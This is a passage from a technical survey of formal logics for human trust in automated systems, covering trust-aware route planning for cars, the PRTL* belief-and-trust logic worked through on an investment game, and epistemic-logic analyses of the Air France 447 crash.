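So $A\;U\;F\,C$ is equivalent to $F\,C$, whatever A is. The part about low trust has no effect, and the formula requires only that the car eventually make its three stops in order and that the estimate be high at the third.

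The second error is in the predicate. "Low" is true when 1 − b(1) is below zero, which would require the probability that trust is 1 to be greater than 1. That is impossible, so "low" is never true and "not low" is always true. Changing "<" to "≤" would hardly help, because "low" would then be true only when the car was completely certain that trust was at the bottom of the scale.

Yu and colleagues' 2023 preprint contains both errors, and their version for ICRA 2024, a robotics conference, uses the same formula and predicate. The formula for their second task has the same form and predicates.

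A smaller mismatch occurs at the end of the journey, because the formula does not require high trust when the car first reaches the last intersection. The car may arrive when its estimate of the driver's trust is low, leave, drive past a few easy incidents and come back once the estimate has risen.

| Requirement in words | What satisfies the printed formula |
|---|---|
| Visit three intersections in order | The same |
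| Trust is never lower than 2 | Any level of trust along the way |
| Trust is probably 6 or 7 on reaching the last intersection | Trust is probably 6 or 7 on some visit to it |

The repair needs a threshold for "low" and an "until" for each leg of the journey. If the designer will accept at most a 20% chance that trust is 1, "low" becomes 0.2 − b(1) < 0. Writing "ok" for "not low", the formula is

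$$\text{ok}\;U\;\Big(\text{stop}_1 \wedge \big(\text{ok}\;U\;(\text{stop}_2 \wedge (\text{ok}\;U\;(\text{stop}_3 \wedge \text{ok} \wedge \text{high})))\big)\Big)$$

Each "until" now ends at a place the car has to reach, so it cannot be satisfied immediately, and "ok" must hold on every leg. The extra "ok" at the last stop is needed because an "until" does not constrain its left-hand side at the moment the right-hand side comes true. To make each "until" end when the car first arrives at the next stop, the designer can replace the "ok" before it with "ok and not yet at the next stop". The repaired formula uses only "until", "and", and "not" applied to single predicates, so it stays within the co-safe version and the same method can handle it.

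The designer could avoid choosing the 20% threshold by using a state predicate for "trust is at least 2", which the logic allows. Like the requirement in words, this predicate is about trust itself. But the car could then never determine for certain whether it had already broken the requirement. With a belief predicate it always can, because the predicate is about the car's own estimate.

### Computing a route

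The synthesis has four steps. First, a standard tool translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads which predicates are true at each step and tracks progress. The printed formula needs only four states: waiting for the first stop, waiting for the second, waiting for the third with high trust, and finished. None of them depends on "low". The repaired formula adds a fifth state for failure, which the machine enters if "low" becomes true before it finishes.

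Second, the method turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are pairs of a position and a belief. The car can compute its own belief, so nothing in this new model is hidden, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

Third, it combines this model with the automaton, so that each state records the car's position, its belief and its progress. A journey satisfies the formula exactly when the combined model reaches the "finished" state, so the problem becomes maximizing the probability of reaching that state.

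Fourth, the method approximates that probability, V, by value iteration. V is 1 in every finished state s, and elsewhere it obeys

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where a is a choice of road, o is what the car then observes, and s′ is the state that follows. The algorithm keeps two bounds on V. The upper one starts at 1 everywhere, and the lower one starts at 1 in finished states and 0 elsewhere. Each pass applies the equation to both at beliefs the car could actually reach, which brings them closer together. Yu and colleagues stopped when the bounds at the starting point were within 0.01 of each other.

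The number of reachable beliefs grows quickly. If the car always succeeds, each incident can change the belief in two ways, depending on whether the driver takes over. A fixed route with 20 incidents can then produce 2²⁰ histories, about a million, before counting any other road. Planners for POMDPs usually avoid this by using the value at one belief to bound the values at others. A threshold makes these bounds unsafe, because at the last stop a 51% chance of high trust counts as full success and a 49% chance as none. Yu and colleagues describe new starting bounds and a new update rule, but they do not explain how their version carries values between beliefs or give running times. Jones and colleagues also point out that finding the exact best strategy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case, so the two bounds may not always meet.

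### Twenty-one drivers

In the simulator study, 21 undergraduates each rode four routes in random order. Each of two tasks had one route from the trust-aware planner and one shortest route. Participants could take over at any incident, and they recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. As a precaution, the car switched to the shortest route if it had not arrived after 20 intersections. The formula would otherwise let it keep driving until trust was high.

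| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First task, trust-aware route | 0.836 | 18 of 21 (0.857) |
| Second task, trust-aware route | 0.729 | 17 of 21 (0.810) |

Both observed rates are higher than the predicted ones, which Yu and colleagues take as validation. However, the prediction is the rate the route should achieve, so a higher result is also an error, though a small one here. The test is also weak because it included so few people. A result of 18 successes in 21 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 95%. If the researchers computed the predictions from the printed formula, the predictions don't cover trust during the journey.

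The comparison with the shortest routes is even less clear. Yu and colleagues report that 0.85 of the trust-aware trips satisfied the formula, against 0.775 of the shortest ones. However, 18 and 17 successes add up to 35 out of 42, or 0.83. The two reported figures match 34 and 31 successes out of 40, so some trips may be missing, but the paper does not explain the difference. If there were 40 trips of each kind, the trust-aware routes did better by three trips. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.60 for the trust-aware routes and 4.39 for the shortest ones. The paper reports no significance test for either comparison and no measure of how much the ratings varied.

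These averages are also hard to reconcile with the success rates. Average trust was well below 5, but most trips on both kinds of route succeeded, and a successful trip had to end with the car more than 50% sure that trust was 6 or 7. Drivers' trust may have climbed steeply towards the end. If it didn't, the car's estimate was higher than the trust that drivers reported, and the researchers would have missed this because they used the estimate to decide whether the last requirement held. Publishing the drivers' own ratings at the final intersection would show which explanation is correct.

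Yu and colleagues also made observations that don't fit their model well. Watching the car handle the same incident several times did not always raise a driver's trust. Trust that stayed low for a long time was hard to rebuild, but the model's next trust level depends only on the current level and the latest incident, not on how long trust has been low. Participants also said they would have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians. The model leaves out braking style, and changing how the car brakes might raise trust more than any choice of roads.

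### Leaving trust out of the formula

Trust can also guide a system without appearing in its specification. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017) simulated three robots supervised by one operator. Their LTL formula requires that each goal eventually be visited by a robot and that the robots avoid obstacles and one another. The software estimates the operator's trust in each robot and gives the more trusted robots more goals. When trust in a robot has risen enough, the software offers to let the operator plan a shorter, riskier path for it. If the robot then gets too close to an obstacle, automatic planning resumes.

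In this design, the proof that the robots will reach all their goals does not depend on the trust estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the robots may divide the work badly, but they still finish. In the car example, a wrong estimate can make the specification appear satisfied when it is not. However, because the robot design leaves trust out, its designer can't guarantee anything about trust.

The simulation does little to show that the estimate tracks trust. The researchers told the operator in writing to report a gain in trust when a robot reached a goal and a loss when it had to change its path to avoid an obstacle, so the reports measured the robots' progress. The researchers also assumed that people intervene more when they trust a robot more, whereas in the driving studies people intervene when they trust the car less. An intervention can therefore raise or lower the estimate depending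 on the system, so a trust model fitted to one system can't be reused for another without changes.

### Raising trust or matching it to the car

Yu and colleagues require a minimum level of trust but set no maximum, so a car that its driver trusts far too much would satisfy even the repaired formula. Yet they cite research showing that the wrong level of trust can lead people to misuse automation as well as to avoid it. The planner could also raise trust by choosing easy roads, where the driver sees only what the car does well.

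Aiming for higher trust does no harm in their experiment, because the experiment keeps Sheng and colleagues' earlier assumption that the car always handles incidents safely. For ethical reasons, Sheng and colleagues showed participants no crashes or near-crashes. If a car never fails, the right level of trust is the highest one, so raising trust is the same as matching it to the car's reliability. The two goals differ only for a car that sometimes fails, and the data contain no failures from which to learn how trust would respond.

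The takeover model already holds what a matching requirement needs. It converts trust into c, the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will cope with a given type of incident, and engineers can measure the car's real success rate for the same type. The designer can then ask which trust levels put the two within, say, 0.1 of each other. If these are levels 4 and 5 for pedestrians, the requirement is

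$$G\big(\text{pedestrian ahead} \rightarrow b(4) + b(5) > 0.8\big)$$

Requiring the car to keep its driver's trust takes the version of the logic with "always", or an "until" that ends at the destination. It also takes a better takeover model, since the present one is wrong about trucks. In addition, c comes from people's decisions about videos, so it mixes their opinion of the car with their willingness to take risks.

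Lowering trust that is too high is a harder problem. In Yu and colleagues' model, the car can only choose which roads to take. Drivers' trust fell in the earlier simulator study when the car met a pedestrian, so a planner required to lower trust might choose roads where it is likely to meet pedestrians. The designer would have to give the car other actions, such as telling the driver how often it fails to handle this kind of incident, and then measure how those actions affect trust.

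Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue for keeping trust "good enough" for the task at hand, which they call satisficing. The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. A search robot may need little trust to look through an empty building and much more when it has to choose between its task and helping a civilian. The team can respond by raising trust, by deliberately lowering it when the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or by giving people more control over the robot so that less trust is required. A formula can express the last option by letting the system switch to a lower level of automation whenever estimated trust is outside the range. In a car, this switch would be another takeover request, so the driver would need enough warning to respond.

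Their framework is an outline, with no formulas or synthesis, and it relies on measuring trust during the mission. Recent studies address this measurement. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as a hidden state and compares the effects of an apology, a promise, an explanation and a denial after a robot fails, all actions a planner could choose. *PPTP* (2025) predicts people's trust in a robot during block-building tasks from physiological signals and task performance. In the car's model, such a signal would be another observation alongside takeovers, and could help to tell a trusting driver from a distracted one. To use it, the designer would have to know how likely each reading is at each of the seven trust levels, preferably for the particular driver.

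## A logic with operators for belief, intention and trust

Yu and colleagues' formula represents a driver's trust as a number from 1 to 7, without recording what the driver trusts the car to do. Two drivers might report the same level of trust even though one doubts that the car can brake for pedestrians and the other doubts only that the feature is switched on. A demonstration would help the first driver, and a dashboard light would help the second.

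A logic can separate these two drivers if it defines trust in terms of beliefs and intentions. Huang and Kwiatkowska proposed such a logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2017). Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik gave the full version in a longer 2019 paper with the same title. PRTL* combines the operators of LTL and PCTL with new ones for what an agent believes, may want, may intend and trusts. Its definitions of trust follow a 2001 theory by Falcone and Castelfranchi, who distinguished believing that someone is able to do a task from believing that they are willing to do it.

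### Alice, Bob and 40 dollars

A PRTL* model is a game between several agents, who may be people or machines. In some steps, the agents choose actions and chance determines the next state. In others, an agent's mind changes and nothing physical happens. Each agent has goals, which are lasting attitudes such as selflessness or a taste for risk, and one intention at a time, which is a plan that determines how the agent acts. Agents cannot see one another's goals or intentions, and they remember everything they have observed.

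The running example is a game that economists use to study trust. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it, Bob turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares, so that each gets 20, or keeps it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep everything, so Alice should withhold, but in experiments most people in Alice's position invest.

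Alice's goal is to be either active, investing 90% of the time, or passive, investing 30% of the time. Bob is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who wants lasting business. An investor shares if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, and otherwise keeps the money.

Before the game starts, each agent also needs what Huang and colleagues call a *preference function*, which is a probability distribution over the other agent's possible goals and intentions. Bob thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist, and that an investor would share with probability 3/4.

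If Alice invests, Bob updates his opinion by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3}=\frac{0.6}{0.7}=\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.86$$

His belief was 0.67 before she invested, below his threshold of 0.7, so her investment turns an investor from keeping to sharing.

Huang and colleagues also describe a simpler construction for reasoning about one agent's beliefs, but their worked example of it does not capture this effect. In that example, Bob has the same belief, below 0.7, whether Alice invests or withholds, so he would always keep the money. The construction assumes that a mental state determines a single action, but Alice's goals determine only the probabilities of her actions.

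### Operators for the mind

With words in place of the papers' single letters, one of which clashes with G for "always", the basic operators are:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Bel}^{\geq q}_A\,\psi$ | A gives ψ a probability of at least q |
| $\mathrm{Goal}_A\,\varphi$ | φ holds whichever of A's possible goals A adopts |
| $\mathrm{Int}_A\,\varphi$ | φ holds whichever of A's possible intentions A adopts |
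| $\mathrm{Cap}_A\,\varphi$ | A has a legal intention that would make φ hold |

An intention is *legal* if the rules of the model allow it, and *possible* if the agent might adopt it given what has happened so far. For Bob, who is an opportunist, the intention to share is legal but not possible.

The names of the goal and intention operators are misleading, because $\mathrm{Goal}_A\,\varphi$ does not mean that A wants φ. For example, $\mathrm{Goal}_{\text{Alice}}\,P_{\leq 0.9}(F\,\text{invest})$ means that Alice invests with probability at most 0.9, whatever her goals are. To write "the driver intends to turn left", a designer has to label the states in which the driver has that intention, just as a designer could label the states in which a drone operator is tired. The belief operator can then refer to the label, as in "the car is at least 90% sure that the driver intends to turn left".

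### Able and willing

*Competence trust* is A's trust that B can do a task, and *disposition trust* is A's trust that B is willing to do it. Both are averages over the histories h that A cannot tell apart, weighted by A's belief $b_A(h)$ in each:

$$\mathrm{CT}_{A,B}(\psi)=\sum_h b_A(h)\,\max_{x\,\in\,\text{legal}}P(\psi\mid h,x)$$

$$\mathrm{DT}_{A,B}(\psi)=\sum_h b_A(h)\,\min_{x\,\in\,\text{possible}}P(\psi\mid h,x)$$

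Here x is one of B's intentions. Competence trust assumes that B adopts the legal intention that is best for the task, and disposition trust assumes that B adopts the worst intention it might actually adopt. The operator $\mathrm{CT}^{\geq q}_{A,B}\,\psi$ is true when competence trust is at least q, and DT is defined likewise for disposition trust. For "at most q", the maximum and minimum are swapped.

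Suppose Alice has just invested and the task is for Bob to share at the next step.

| | If Bob is an investor (probability 1/2) | If Bob is an opportunist (probability 1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Alice's belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Alice is certain that Bob can share and much less sure that he will. Operators can also be nested. The formula $\mathrm{Bel}^{\geq 0.7}_{\text{Bob}}\,\mathrm{DT}^{\geq 0.5}_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}\,X\,\text{share}$ means that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in his willingness is at least 0.5. The formula is true here because her trust is 1/2 whether she is active or passive.

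### One formula, read aloud

Huang and Kwiatkowska write down, but do not evaluate, a formula in which Alice almost surely comes to trust Bob to some degree q. With the task of sharing and with numbers filled in, a formula of this kind is

$$P_{\geq 0.9}\big(F\;\mathrm{DT}^{\geq 0.5}_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}\;X\,\text{share}\big)$$

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.9, Alice will at some point trust Bob, to a degree of at least 0.5, to be willing to share at the next step. The 0.9 is the minimum probability across runs of the game, and the 0.5 is the minimum degree of Alice's trust within a run.

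A checker evaluates the formula from the task outwards. Bob can share at the next step only if Alice has just invested. At that moment her disposition trust is 1/2, which meets the threshold, so the formula's truth depends on how likely Alice is to invest. Temporal operators in PRTL* assume that everyone keeps their present goals, so this probability is 0.9 if Alice is active, which makes the formula true, and 0.3 if she is passive, which makes it false.

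It would be false of both with a trust threshold of 0.7. Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest that Alice might invest only if her trust in Bob's willingness to share is at least 0.7. If Alice had the 2019 numbers and followed this rule, she would never invest, so she would never see the behaviour that could change her mind.

### Trust that depends on the other person's mind

Alice's disposition trust is 1/2, but she believes the probability that Bob will share is only 3/8. The values differ because disposition trust depends on Bob's real intentions, which Alice cannot see, while her belief depends on her guesses about them.

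Oddly, Alice's disposition trust can fall without any change in what she knows or thinks. Suppose Bob had started out thinking that Alice was active with probability 0.4 instead of 2/3. After she invested, his belief would be 0.67, still below his threshold, so he would keep the money even as an investor. Alice's disposition trust would then be 0. Her belief that Bob will share would still be 3/8, so a questionnaire given to her could not detect the fall in her "trust".

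Taking the minimum over possible intentions also causes a problem. If Bob, an investor, shares the money 99 times in 100, keeping it is still a possible intention, so disposition trust in him is 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents only one or a few possible intentions at a time.

Huang and colleagues also discuss replacing Bob's real intentions with Alice's probabilities for them. In the example, disposition trust would then be 3/8, the same as her belief. This version is much closer to what psychologists mean by trust and would better suit a requirement about a driver or a patient. They kept the original definition because the alternative requires preferences about preferences when operators are nested.

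### Depending on someone

A may depend on B without trusting B. *Strong dependence* is meant to hold when B can decide whether a task succeeds. The 2019 definition is

$$\big(\neg\mathrm{Bel}^{\geq q}_A\,\psi\wedge\mathrm{CT}^{\geq q}_{A,B}\,\psi\big)\;\vee\;\big(\mathrm{Bel}^{\geq q}_A\,\psi\wedge\neg\mathrm{CT}^{\geq q}_{A,B}\,\psi\big)$$

The part before the "or" covers help. With q = 0.7, Alice's belief of 3/8 is too low and her competence trust of 1 is high enough, so she strongly depends on Bob. The 2017 definition used disposition trust instead of competence trust, so at the same threshold it would not count Alice as dependent on Bob. The 2019 version is better because a patient who doubts that a nurse will come still depends on the nurse.

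The part after the "or" is supposed to cover interference, as when a car will stay in its lane unless the driver grabs the wheel. But that part cannot be true while B's present intention is legal, because competence trust takes B's best legal intention and so is never lower than A's belief. Replacing $\neg\mathrm{CT}^{\geq q}$ with $\mathrm{CT}^{<q}$ would repair the definition, because for upper limits the operator takes B's worst legal intention.

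*Weak dependence* holds when A expects B's likely intentions to give the task a better chance than any intention A could adopt.

### What a computer can check

No algorithm can check every PRTL* formula on every model, even if the formula concerns the beliefs of a single agent. An agent's belief depends on everything it has observed, so a finite game can produce infinitely many different beliefs. Huang and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists by encoding a question about probabilistic automata, which read a word and accept it with some probability. The question is whether an automaton accepts some word with at least a given probability, and no algorithm can answer it for every automaton. No algorithm can always work out an agent's intentions either, when those intentions follow rules that depend on beliefs, as Bob's do.

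The difficulty comes from partial observation. If A can see the whole state, including B's mind, A's belief is the true probability, competence trust reduces to Cap, and disposition trust reduces to Int. Huang and colleagues identified three restricted versions of the problem that a computer can solve.

| Restricted version | What a designer can write | What the designer gives up | Cost of checking |
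|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded steps (BPRTL*) | Beliefs, trust and nested beliefs over a fixed number of steps, with intentions that depend on beliefs | "Always", "eventually" and "until" | At most exponential time |
| One agent, long run (PRTL*₁) | "Always", "eventually" and "until" applied to one agent's beliefs and trust | Nested beliefs, intentions that depend on beliefs, and trust inside a probability requirement | Polynomial memory |
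| Certainty only (PQRTL*₁) | Whenever a task is done, A will become certain of it with at least a given probability | Every degree of belief or trust below 1, and tasks that can come undone | Polynomial time |

The formula about Alice falls outside all three. It uses "eventually", it puts trust inside a probability requirement, and 0.5 is short of certainty. In so short a game a designer can rewrite it with "next". Starting from the moment when Alice is about to choose,

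$$P_{\geq 0.9}\,X\;\mathrm{DT}^{\geq 0.5}_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}\;P_{\geq 1}\,X\,\text{share}$$

gives the same answer and belongs to the bounded version. A drive of unknown length offers no such way out.

The long-run version also requires a belief or trust formula to have the same truth value whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. A driver whose trust climbs past 0.7 over ten good trips violates this condition, because the trips make it more likely that the car is reliable without ruling out that it is unreliable. The condition therefore excludes the gradual growth of trust that researchers most want to describe.

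The certainty version is narrow but useful. A designer could require that once a drone has landed for good, its operator will with probability at least 0.99 become certain that it has:

$$G\big(\text{landed}\rightarrow P_{\geq 0.99}(F\;\mathrm{Bel}^{\geq 1}_{\text{operator}}\,\text{landed})\big)$$

Belief with probability 1 is close to what logics of knowledge call knowing.

In their 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues left a working model checker for later and planned to start with the bounded version. They also proposed letting agents forget old observations, which would make the agents more like people and, if they forgot enough, make checking decidable.

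### Trust without psychology

*Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, 2020) defines trust between software agents without using beliefs, intentions or probabilities. The formula T(i, j, φ) means that agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ. Each agent stores a list with one entry for every other agent. T(i, j, φ) is true if φ holds in every other state that the system can reach from the present one and in which i's entry for j has the same value as now.

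The logic adds operators for groups. *Everyone trust* holds when each member of a group trusts the agent. *Distributed trust* pools the members' trust, so if one buyer trusts a seller to ship the goods and another trusts the seller to ensure that shipped goods arrive, the pair trusts the seller to deliver. Under *propagated trust*, a buyer who trusts a seller also trusts a courier whom the seller trusts.

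In an earlier logic by some of the same researchers, i could trust j to bring about φ only while φ was still false. Drawel and colleagues dropped this condition after showing that it implied that whenever i trusted j about something, i also trusted j that this trust did not exist. The new definition still has a gap. T(i, j, φ) is true for every φ, including impossible ones, if the system can reach no other matching state, as may happen when a transaction is over.

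Checking takes much less computation than for PRTL*. Drawel and colleagues translate the model and the formula into an ordinary temporal logic without probabilities, then check the translation with a standard tool. The checking time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. They tested an ordering protocol between buyers and sellers, with formulas such as "it is possible that everyone in the group comes to trust the seller to deliver". With 66 agents, the model had about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ reachable states and the check took 31 minutes.

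| Requirement | PRTL* | Drawel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's trust that the car will brake never exceeds 0.9 | Yes | No, trust has no degrees |
| The patient trusts the robot's ability to help but not its willingness | Yes | No |
| Every member of the crew trusts the drone to return | Yes, with one condition per person | Yes |
| A new operator trusts the drone because a trusted colleague does | No operator for it | Yes |

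This approach works well for trading software because an agent's entry for a seller is a variable that a programmer sets. A driver has no such variable, so someone would have to decide what the driver's entry for the car is and when it changes. The logic provides no theory for making those decisions.

### Preference functions for real people

PRTL* has such a theory, but for each person the modeller must supply the probabilities that this person assigns to every other agent's goals and intentions, in every situation where those might change. Huang and colleagues suggest basing these probabilities on past experience or social norms, or making them equal when there is no information. They also mention sensors that estimate trust from brain activity and skin response. All the numbers in the 2017 and 2019 papers are illustrative, and neither paper fits a preference function to data.

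The results can be sensitive to these numbers. In the trust game, an investor Bob shares after Alice invests only if his initial probability that she is active was above 0.4375. A modeller would therefore predict sharing if they estimated that probability at 0.45 but not at 0.42, a difference few questionnaires could detect.

PRTL* also limits what a person can be wrong about. Agents may disagree about one another's minds, but they all use the same correct probabilities for physical events. The logic therefore cannot directly represent a driver who overestimates how well the car brakes in the rain, although the papers' example of overtrust is a fatal Tesla crash in Autopilot mode. The modeller would have to represent the car's braking ability as one of the car's hidden goals, "good in rain" or "poor in rain", and give the driver an overly optimistic preference function for it.

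With that workaround, the logic can express an upper limit on trust, which Yu and colleagues' formula left out. Huang and Kwiatkowska give the example of an agency that rates Bob at q on his investment record. If $\mathrm{DT}^{>q}_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$ holds for the statement that he is an investor, Alice trusts him too much. For a car, q would be its measured success rate.

Later work fitted a different model to people. *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming* (2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes games whose players care about emotions as well as money and choose better options more often, but not always. Its software, also available as the library *webppl cognitive agents*, can infer a player's characteristics from their behaviour. In an experiment where people played the trust game against a bot, the software predicted their behaviour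 as well as the best existing methods, and in some circumstances better. The logic had no such evidence from real people, but the experiment concerns a game about money, and the software simulates and predicts behaviour instead of checking a formula against every run.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) puts beliefs into the players' payoffs instead of using preference functions, so a player can be disappointed or can respond to another's confidence. The paper's prototype is built on the PRISM-games model checker. In one example, someone submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two reviewers. One always rejects, and the other prefers to accept if the proposer's expected chance of success is above 1/6. The software looks for equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy and everyone's expectations are correct. There are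 three, in which the persuadable reviewer accepts always, never, or one time in three.

The equilibrium determines what people believe, so the modeller no longer has to guess. Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the method to several traffic scenarios. But drivers' expectations are always correct in this kind of equilibrium, so it cannot show what happens when a driver trusts a car too much.

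## The pilots of Air France flight 447 and logics of knowledge

To require that a car never hand over control unless the driver knows the handover is coming, a designer needs a definition of "knows" that a computer can apply. Logics of knowledge have offered one for decades. They define knowledge as certainty, so unlike PRTL*, they need no probabilities for what people think. Two groups of researchers have tried such logics on the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots lacked vital knowledge.

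### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The primary source is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people, and the captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested. At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched from "normal law", in which computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to a form of "alternate law", in which they do not.

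The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the co-pilot at the controls kept making mostly nose-up inputs. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

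The stall warning stopped during the stall. It depends on readings of the wings' angle to the air, which the A330's computers reject when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

Wang and Pinto credit the American NTSB with finding that, right before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on the cockpit display. But the BEA ran the investigation, and the NTSB only took part as the representative of the country that made the engines. The BEA thought instead that the crew may have doubted the stall warning, but that the pilot flying was probably trusting the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display that at times called for the nose to go up.

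### What it means for a machine to know

The formula $K_a\,\varphi$ means that agent a knows φ. It is true if φ holds in every situation that a cannot tell apart from the present one. A program cannot tell two situations apart if its memory is the same in both. An autopilot whose altimeter reads 35,000 feet knows that it is above 30,000 feet if the altimeter cannot be wrong by more than 100 feet. If the model allows the altimeter to fail, the autopilot does not know this.

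This definition makes every agent *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows. It also gives every agent *negative introspection*:

$$\neg K_a\,\varphi \rightarrow K_a\,\neg K_a\,\varphi$$

If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. This is because an agent does not know φ when φ is false in at least one of the situations it cannot tell apart. This group of situations is the same for the agent in each of them, so the agent does not know φ in any of them, and therefore knows that it does not know φ.

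Both properties are reasonable for machines, because K describes what information a program's memory holds, whether or not the program computes what follows from it. An engineer can use K to check whether a controller has enough information to act safely.

The pilots of flight 447 seem to have lacked negative introspection about the stall. The proposition "the aircraft is not stalling" was false, so they cannot have known it. Negative introspection would then require them to know that they did not know it, and so to realise that the aircraft might be stalling. Nothing they said suggests that they did. By contrast, they knew that they did not know their airspeed, since both remarked about ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected that the speed readings had gone.

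The recorders captured the pilots' words and control inputs but not their beliefs. The BEA thought the pilot flying might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case negative introspection would fail. It also considered that he might have heard the stall warning and distrusted it. He may then have been aware that a stall was possible, and negative introspection could have held.

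The crew were not logically omniscient either. While the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, its nose was up to 15 degrees above the horizon and its engines were at first close to full power. Someone who knew those three facts and enough aerodynamics could have deduced the stall. The captain returned at about this point but did not deduce it. Wang and Pinto list several proposals for weakening the assumption of logical omniscience. One is algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows only what a given procedure can work out. They also found very little work that applies logics of knowledge to human operators.

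### Counting the situations that fit the instruments

*Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents* (Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, 2014) added degrees of belief to a temporal logic that already had K, and applied it to flight 447. *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2016) extended the work. A program derives the degree of belief by counting. If 200 situations in the model fit everything the pilot can observe, and the aircraft is stalling in three of them, the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is 1.5%. A degree of 100% is the same as K.

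They then checked the formula

$$EF\big(\text{stall} \wedge B^{<0.05}_{\text{pilot}}\,\text{stall}\big)$$

where $EF$ means that at least one run reaches such a moment. In words, the aircraft can get into a stall in which the pilot's degree of belief that it is stalling is below 5%.

The model came from an existing simulation of the accident. It divides speed, altitude, attitude and other quantities into a few bands each, and lets sensors fail. From level flight at 38,000 feet it can reach about 160,000 situations. The program took less than 8 seconds to check the model and found 25 situations that match the formula. In five of them the degree of belief was below 1.5%. The Pitot probes were frozen, the nose was up, the speed was very low and the stall warning was silent. Lowering the nose in these situations restarts the warning, as it did on the flight.

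These percentages depend on the modeller's choices. The model has no failure rates, so every situation counts equally, however unlikely. Suppose 100 situations fit the instrument readings and four of them are stalls, which gives 4%. If the modeller splits the lowest band of true speed in two, and this doubles only the stalls, eight situations out of 104 are stalls. The degree of belief rises to 7.7% and the formula no longer flags the situation, although nothing about the pilot has changed.

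The pilot in the model also differs from the real ones, knowing only the present readings and following the required procedures, including the response to a stall warning. The warning in the model is never false, so a pilot who hears it is 100% sure of a stall. The model therefore cannot reproduce the 54 seconds in which the warning sounded and the crew did not respond. It fits only the period after the warning stopped, when the BEA thought it was probably too late to recover. Chen and colleagues state that they did not aim to represent the accident accurately.

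They suggest adding a visual stall indicator that keeps working at low speed. It would rule out some of the situations that the pilot considers possible and so raise the lowest degree of belief. The BEA had already recommended that European regulators review how the warning works at very low speeds and when to require a visual signal alongside it.

### A proof about a pilot's ignorance

Ahrenbach and Goodloe took a different approach in *agent safety logic*, which removes negative introspection from the definition of knowledge. The master's thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* applied the logic to a class of pilot errors. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) added actions to the logic and applied it to flight 447.

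Every action in this version has a safety condition. For a hard nose-up input, the condition s is that the aircraft is in normal law and all three airspeed readings show cruising speed. The main assumption about people is that a pilot acts only if they believe that the action is safe. With K for what the pilot knows and B for what the pilot believes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The pilot pulled the nose up hard, so the pilot believed s: $B\,s$.
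2. The aircraft was in alternate law, so s was false. Nobody can know something false: $\neg K\,s$.
3. Someone who believes something also believes that they know it: $B\,K\,s$.
4. If the pilot had known that they did not know s, they would have believed it too, which contradicts step 3. Therefore $\neg K\,\neg K\,s$.

Ahrenbach proved in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof, that the pilot did not know the safety condition and did not know that they did not know it. Coq can confirm that this conclusion follows from the axioms and the description of the flight, but not that the axioms or the description are true of the pilots.

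The flight recorder did not store the airspeed on the right-hand display, so Ahrenbach assumed that it stayed correct. This is doubtful, because the BEA concluded that all three airspeed sources had failed and that the right-hand display was wrong for up to 61 seconds. The error does not affect the proof, since alternate law is enough to make s false.

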